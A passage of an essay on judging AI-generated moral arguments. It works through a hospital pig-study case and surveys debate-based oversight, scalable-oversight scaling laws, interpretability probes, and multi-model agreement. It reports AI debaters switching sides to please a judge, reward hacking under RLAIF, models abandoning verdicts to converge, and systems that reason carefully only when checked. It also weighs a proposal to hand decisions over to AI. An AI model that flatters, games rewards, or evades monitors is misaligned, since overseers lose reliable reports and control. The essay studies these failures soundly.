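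The strict judge faced the same trade-off earlier. A reader strict enough to reject all sophistry would also have rejected Bentham's arguments. Better tests can reduce both kinds of error, accepting sophistry and rejecting good arguments, but making the same tests stricter or more lenient reduces one while increasing the other.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013) makes the best-known case for strictness. A friend in business had complained to him that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments, which means accepting a valid argument's conclusion even if it is unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander thinks most people are wise to lack this skill. He describes reading books of eccentric ancient history that convinced him completely, then rebuttals that convinced him just as completely, then replies to the rebuttals. Eventually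 he concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in such fields.

If false arguments convince someone as often as true ones do, her being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true, and she should keep the view she started with. She can be right not to act on an argument she can't refute. This is a good rule for a reader facing a system that can out-argue her on any side of any question.

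The drawback is that she is left with whatever morality she already had. Alexander limits his policy mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, where he relies on experts. That works tolerably well for ancient history. But a reader who relied on experts about sodomy in 1785 would have found Blackstone, Montesquieu and Voltaire all condemning it, and would have gone on supporting hanging as the punishment.

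The policy is also easy to abuse. A slaveholder who couldn't answer Douglass could tell himself that clever arguments prove nothing. If the committee member distrusts her judgment only when an argument is unwelcome, she is rationalizing. She should be equally unwilling to act on the argument that lets her approve the study.

### Believing a conclusion and acting on it

A reader can take an argument seriously without fully accepting it, by becoming somewhat more confident in its conclusion or by acting on it in a way she can undo.

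Suppose acting on an argument does an amount of good *G* if it is sound and an amount of harm *L* if it is unsound. Acting is better than not acting if

chance that the argument is sound > *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*)

Suppose, as before, that 10% of novel moral arguments are sound. The table shows how well a reader must tell sound arguments from unsound ones before her accepting an argument justifies each step. The sizes of the good and the harm are invented.

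| Step | Chance of soundness needed | How many times likelier she must be to accept a sound argument than an unsound one |
|---|---|---|
| Act reversibly, where the possible good is five times the possible harm | 17% | 1.8 |
| Believe that the argument is more likely sound than not | 50% | 9 |
| Act irreversibly, where the possible harm is 19 times the possible good | 95% | 171 |

The judge who accepted 80% of sound arguments and 41% of unsound ones was about twice as likely to accept a sound argument as an unsound one. Her acceptance would justify the reversible step but nothing else in the table. It can therefore be reasonable to act on a moral argument while still believing it is probably wrong.

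Even an English legislator who thought Bentham was probably mistaken had reason to suspend the executions, because Parliament could resume them later but could not undo a hanging. The same reasoning does not support acting on Fitzhugh's argument. Someone who enslaved free workers because of it, then changed his mind, could not have given back the years he had taken from them.

A sophist could exploit this calculation by claiming that an enormous amount of good, *G*, is at stake, which would make the required chance as small as he likes. The reader therefore has to estimate the stakes independently. Even then, as Dale and Saad note, it is hard to compare amounts of value between moral theories. A utilitarian and a Kantian, for example, may not agree on what would count as five times as much good.

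Dale and Saad recommend that powerful AI systems err on the side of changing their values too little in response to debunking arguments. They reason that a good response to such an argument wouldn't make a dangerous system safe, but a bad response could make almost any safe system dangerous. They also suggest training systems to ask a human overseer for approval before any high-stakes action. As a test, they imagine giving several AI systems with different moral outlooks fabricated evidence that evolution explains our belief that premature death is bad. The systems then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If even one votes no, the systems don't act, and overseers can correct that decision if it turns out to be wrong.

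This caution assumes that doing nothing is safer than acting. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the assumption fails in combat or on a highway. It also failed in 1785, when doing nothing meant the hangings continued. The choice should depend on which option leaves room for correction, and sometimes that is the new option.

The retirement clause is the more reversible part of the committee member's decision. If the hospital keeps the surviving pigs alive and later decides that it owes them nothing, it has lost some money, though that money might have helped patients. It couldn't undo killing them if it later decided that it had owed them a long life. She could therefore reasonably insist on the clause while doubting the argument about debts. Her vote to approve the study needs much stronger support than an argument she read twice and couldn't refute, because some of the pigs may die during the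 operation.

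## Checking the system that produced the argument

The committee member can apply every test she knows to the system's argument and still be unsure whether putting a pig at risk creates a debt to it. Evidence about the system might then help, if it shows that the system would have been less likely to endorse the claim if the claim were false. Consistency alone doesn't show this, because a model can give the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options.

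### Two systems argue in front of a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one check in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards each system only for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the pig case, an opponent could help its case by pointing out that soldiers serve under an agreement and pigs don't, a difference the committee member had missed.

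*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) soon raised two open questions about debate: whether the claim about lying holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about the text, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and others, found that when there was no hidden text, judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone. A dispute about what a hospital owes its pigs is more like the second case, since neither debater has a text that contains the answer.

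Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI adviser, which defended the wrong answer half the time, the share ended at about 50%. Having an opponent seems to help, although 57.6% is not far above guessing. Most of the AI judges gained little or nothing.

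*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate guided people toward the facts better than a single adviser did. In that study, however, AI judges that imitated people with particular beliefs were more accurate than the human judges (78.5% compared with 70.1%). The two studies therefore differ on whether developers could replace human judges with AI.

Style can sway a judge even when an opponent argues the other side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) added devices such as jargon or extra length to one side of debates about detective stories. Verdicts moved an average of 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit.

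Debate can also be used to train models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, rewarded a model for convincing a weaker model, the judge, that its solutions to mathematics problems were correct. When the model had no opponent, the judge's approval rose while accuracy eventually fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But in early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so the researchers imposed limits of up to 150 words. They acknowledge that a short limit can keep a critic from making a subtle point. That would be a serious problem in ethics, where the subtle point may decide the question.

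Mathematical guarantees for debate don't clearly extend to moral arguments either. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives guarantees only for "sufficiently stable" problems, roughly those where small errors about individual steps don't change the answer. In the argument about the pigs, nearly everything depends on one premise, so a small error about that premise could change the answer.

### Debates without an answer key

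Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate on moral and other contested questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). They asked four models 300 such questions, repeatedly and in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model gave a stable answer. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

In some debates, a model could choose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with it. Models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched without the description. Developers could avoid this by assigning the sides. Speaking order was another problem, because the second speaker had an advantage in nearly every pairing when the debaters took turns.

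Models won more often when they defended the view they had given at the start. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge, a language model probably trained on similar text, already shared the debaters' views. It picked its usual side of a question in about 85% of the debates, largely regardless of which models were arguing. But some questions had one clearly better answer, and a good judge would also be consistent on those. Without an answer key, it is hard to tell whether the judge recognized the right answer or just favored the same side every time.

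GPT-5 then compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own view. It rated the arguments against that view as clearer and more relevant, so a judge who rewards better writing may favor a position its author doesn't hold.

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) had AI systems debate 131 everyday moral conflicts while playing people of different backgrounds. The political outlooks and personalities assigned to the debaters affected both their first verdicts and how often they reached agreement.

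A debate might still be the best way for the committee member to find out what the system left out. But she would have to weigh whatever it omitted herself, and a second skilled advocate doesn't obviously make her better at that.

### A record on questions that have answers

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a check that doesn't require anyone to judge moral arguments. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would build several very capable systems with different *epistemic constitutions*, or general rules of reasoning. The systems might differ in whether they rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases or on broad principles, and in whether they prefer simple theories or theories that fit the data closely. Developers would test which rules work best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put moral questions to the systems that follow those rules.

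Checking a system's forecasts against what happens is more reliable than asking whether readers approve of them, because persuading readers to like a forecast doesn't make it come true. A system that often contradicts itself or misjudges evidence would probably also be a poor moral adviser, so a bad record is a good reason to reject it as one.

We learn less from a good record, because ethics may depend on where the reasoning starts. Suppose two systems follow the same rules and have equally good records. One starts with the intuition that anyone who puts an animal at risk owes it something, and the other with the intuition that debts arise only from agreements. Both reason without error and reach opposite conclusions about the pigs. We can't tell from their forecasts which is right.

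Bentham's Bulldog raises this objection himself and answers that the training of very advanced systems might also give them generally accurate intuitions. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it, but an AI system needn't have this weakness. That is a good answer for intuitions that come from a known bias, but it doesn't help with the two systems above, since neither is obviously biased.

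The choice of rules can also settle a moral question in advance. Preferring simple theories has often worked well in physics. If developers selected a system for this preference, it might favor utilitarianism, which has one basic principle, over the many separate duties most people accept. Perhaps it should, but success in physics doesn't show that simplicity is a guide to moral truth.

A system may also be able to reason well without being disposed to do so, which worries Carlsmith. It could reason carefully when someone will check its answer and tell people what they want to hear when nobody can. Developers can hide which forecasts they plan to score, but a capable system would infer that they have no answer key for a question about what we owe to pigs.

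### When separately built systems agree

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests asking several systems and trusting them on subjects where they agree. Suppose three systems each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If their mistakes are independent and all three agree, they have a 93% chance of being right. If all three learned the same answer from the same source, the chance is still 70%.

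Real systems fall somewhere in between. Their developers train them on overlapping text, pay people with similar tastes to rate their answers, and sometimes use one model's output to train another. If raters everywhere prefer answers that affirm they are in the right, separately built systems may all learn to give that kind of answer.

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1,000 conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", selected for strong disagreement among readers. The models chose among five verdicts. Before any discussion, pairs of models agreed in 53–66% of cases.

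This is less agreement than it seems. GPT-4.1 sided with the writer 84.9% of the time and Gemini 50.9%. They agreed with each other in 53.6% of cases, but at those rates they would have agreed in 43–49% of cases even if their verdicts had been unrelated.

After up to four rounds of discussion, the two models agreed in about 83% of cases. But GPT-4.1 had changed its verdict in only 0.6% of the 1,000 debates, while Gemini had done so in 41%. Nearly all of the new agreement therefore came from Gemini adopting GPT-4.1's verdict. Someone who saw only the final answers could easily think the two models had reached the same verdict independently.

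Discussion can also move every participant in the same direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that all six models tested became more accepting of directly harming one person to benefit others after discussing such cases in pairs or groups of three. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5's stated positions shifted in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions. Developers who want independent opinions should therefore collect them before the models read each other's answers.

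Diversity does seem to help AI panels correct their members' mistakes on questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven AI judges, giving some a true starting belief and others a false one. In panels of identical models, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer in 16.5% of cases and adopted one in 8.6%. In panels that mixed models from three companies and gave them different personas, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer in 11.1% of cases and adopted one in 27.8%. The experiment was about technology rather than ethics.

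Disagreement between systems may be more useful than agreement. If three systems give the committee member three different accounts of what the hospital owes, and the answer doesn't depend on who is asking, then at least two are wrong and she knows not to rely on any of them alone.

### A ladder of judges

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a chain of AI judges. If people can judge philosophy somewhat better than they can write it, philosophers could train an AI system slightly better at it than themselves. That system could judge the next one, and so on. He admits that at some level a judge may no longer recognize work better than its own, but he would be surprised if the ability stopped abruptly.

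Even if it never stops, small errors accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability *p* provided the earlier ones did, and a failure is permanent,

chance that all *n* steps succeed = *p*^*n*

| Reliability of each step | Chance that ten steps all succeed |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) use the same multiplication in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* to study weaker systems that oversee stronger ones. For one kind of debate, they estimate a 51.7% chance of success when the final system is 400 points stronger on a chess-style rating scale. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage would be expected to score about 91%. The chance of successful oversight falls further for stronger systems.

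Failures may not be permanent, since a better reasoner might detect its teacher's mistake, as people sometimes do. However, each judge in the sequence learned what counts as good philosophy from the one before. A slight preference for confident verdicts could therefore grow with every step, and each new judge would rate the change as an improvement.

More basically, nobody knows how reliable a step is in ethics. Kenton and colleagues could compare their judge's verdicts with the correct answers and see when accuracy began to fall. They note that without such answers, developers can't tell when to stop training. The builders of a moral ladder would have the same problem, and their last judge might be worse than their fourth.

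### Looking inside the system

Researchers can also examine how a system reaches its verdicts instead of what it writes about them. They can record a model's internal activity, look for a pattern that accompanies agreement with the user, and alter it to see whether the answer changes. If suppressing that pattern reversed the verdict on the pigs, the committee member would have good reason to suspect that the argument was a rationalization. The counterfactual test checks for the same kind of dependence without examining the model's internal activity, but someone has to guess which fact or remark to change.

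A detector built for one kind of failure may miss another. For example, the probe that recognized deliberately flawed code did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' programming model. Reading a system's written reasoning is easier than reading its internal activity, but that reasoning may not have produced the answer. If developers train a system until it passes the inspection, it may reach the same bad verdicts in a way the detector misses, which would be another example of Goodhart's law.

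If the inspection worked perfectly and showed that the verdict depended on the risk to the pigs and not at all on the reader's wishes, it would rule out flattery. It wouldn't show that risk creates a debt, because a careful and impartial reasoner can start from a false premise.

### Accepting a conclusion one cannot follow

Passing several checks would be more convincing than passing one if the checks failed for different reasons. Suppose a surprising moral conclusion has a 10% chance of being right, and a system whose conclusion is right is twice as likely to pass each check as one whose conclusion is wrong. If the system passes five independent checks, the chance that its conclusion is right rises to 78%. If the checks share a weakness, so that a system that passes one passes them all, the chance rises to only 18%. Nobody knows where the five checks lie between these extremes.

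Suppose a system passes these checks and then tells the committee member that the hospital must not run the study at all, for reasons too complex for her to follow. She has to decide whether to trust its conclusion.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills argues that we shouldn't just adopt someone else's moral verdict. She describes Eleanor, who has started to wonder about eating meat. Instead of thinking about it further, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who says it is wrong, and she believes him. Hills grants that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says she doesn't understand why. Someone who understands a moral conclusion can explain it in her own words and work out what follows in a similar case. For Hills, being a good person includes acting for the reasons that make an action right, so we should use moral advice to improve our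 own thinking.

Understanding the argument also has a practical use. If the committee member votes no because the system said so, she can't tell whether the ban should cover sheep, or a study that only scans the animals' hearts. She would have to ask the system about each new case, and she would be less likely to notice if its answers got worse.

David Enoch defends the opposite view in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He considers a person who tends to support his country's wars when they begin and later decides they were wrong, while his friend sees this from the start. Enoch thinks this person should defer to his friend when the next war comes. Relying on his own judgment would raise the risk of supporting an unjust war, and the interests of the people his mistake would harm matter much more than his wish to reach his own moral conclusions.

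Enoch's argument is persuasive if one adviser is known to be more reliable. The pigs and the patients will suffer if the committee member gets this wrong, and they have little reason to care how well she understands her vote. She can admire the understanding Hills describes and still conclude that it doesn't justify a worse decision.

But his example also shows why deferring to an AI system is harder to justify. The man trusts his friend because he later came to agree with him, presumably after learning more about the wars. If an AI system is persuasive enough, the committee member may come to agree with it whether or not it was right. Her later agreement would then be poor evidence that the system is reliable, especially if it had supplied most of the arguments she heard in the meantime.

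### Handing over the decisions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes much further than deferring on a single vote, proposing that people eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions because such systems could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than we are. He argues that they should revise their values through reflection rather than preserve ours, since nearly every past society committed serious wrongs it failed to recognize, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception.

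He thinks it would be a mistake to merely consult such systems. People already make the moral changes they find easy, so they will tend to be inclined to ignore the advice they most need. This is a strong argument against trusting our reluctance, but it gives no reason to trust the advice, because people would also resist a false moral conclusion that demanded a lot of them.

He compares a human veto over a wiser AI system to an amateur's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. We know that Carlsen plays better than an amateur because he wins. In ethics, we have to rely on the checks instead, and so far they are much weaker evidence.

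The proposal includes safeguards. Before people hand over most decisions, they should have strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims. By then, the systems should also have stable preferences that change only for good reasons. They should have made good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and spent time advising people on more important decisions. Professional philosophers could help assess whether the systems reason better than the best humans. To keep one company from promoting its own interests, governments could require systems from rival companies to agree on a plan.

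These conditions would catch many bad systems, but they have the same gaps as the checks. Running a company well is little evidence that a system knows what we owe to pigs. Philosophers can recognize a skillful argument more easily than a sound one, and rival systems can make the same mistake.

Bentham's Bulldog is right that human control has its own dangers. An AI system could be an improvement without being infallible, and refusing to listen to a better moral reasoner could prolong great wrongs. He suggests that an early handover should be reversible, with a legal process for people to take power back, but that would protect them only against mistakes they can still recognize.
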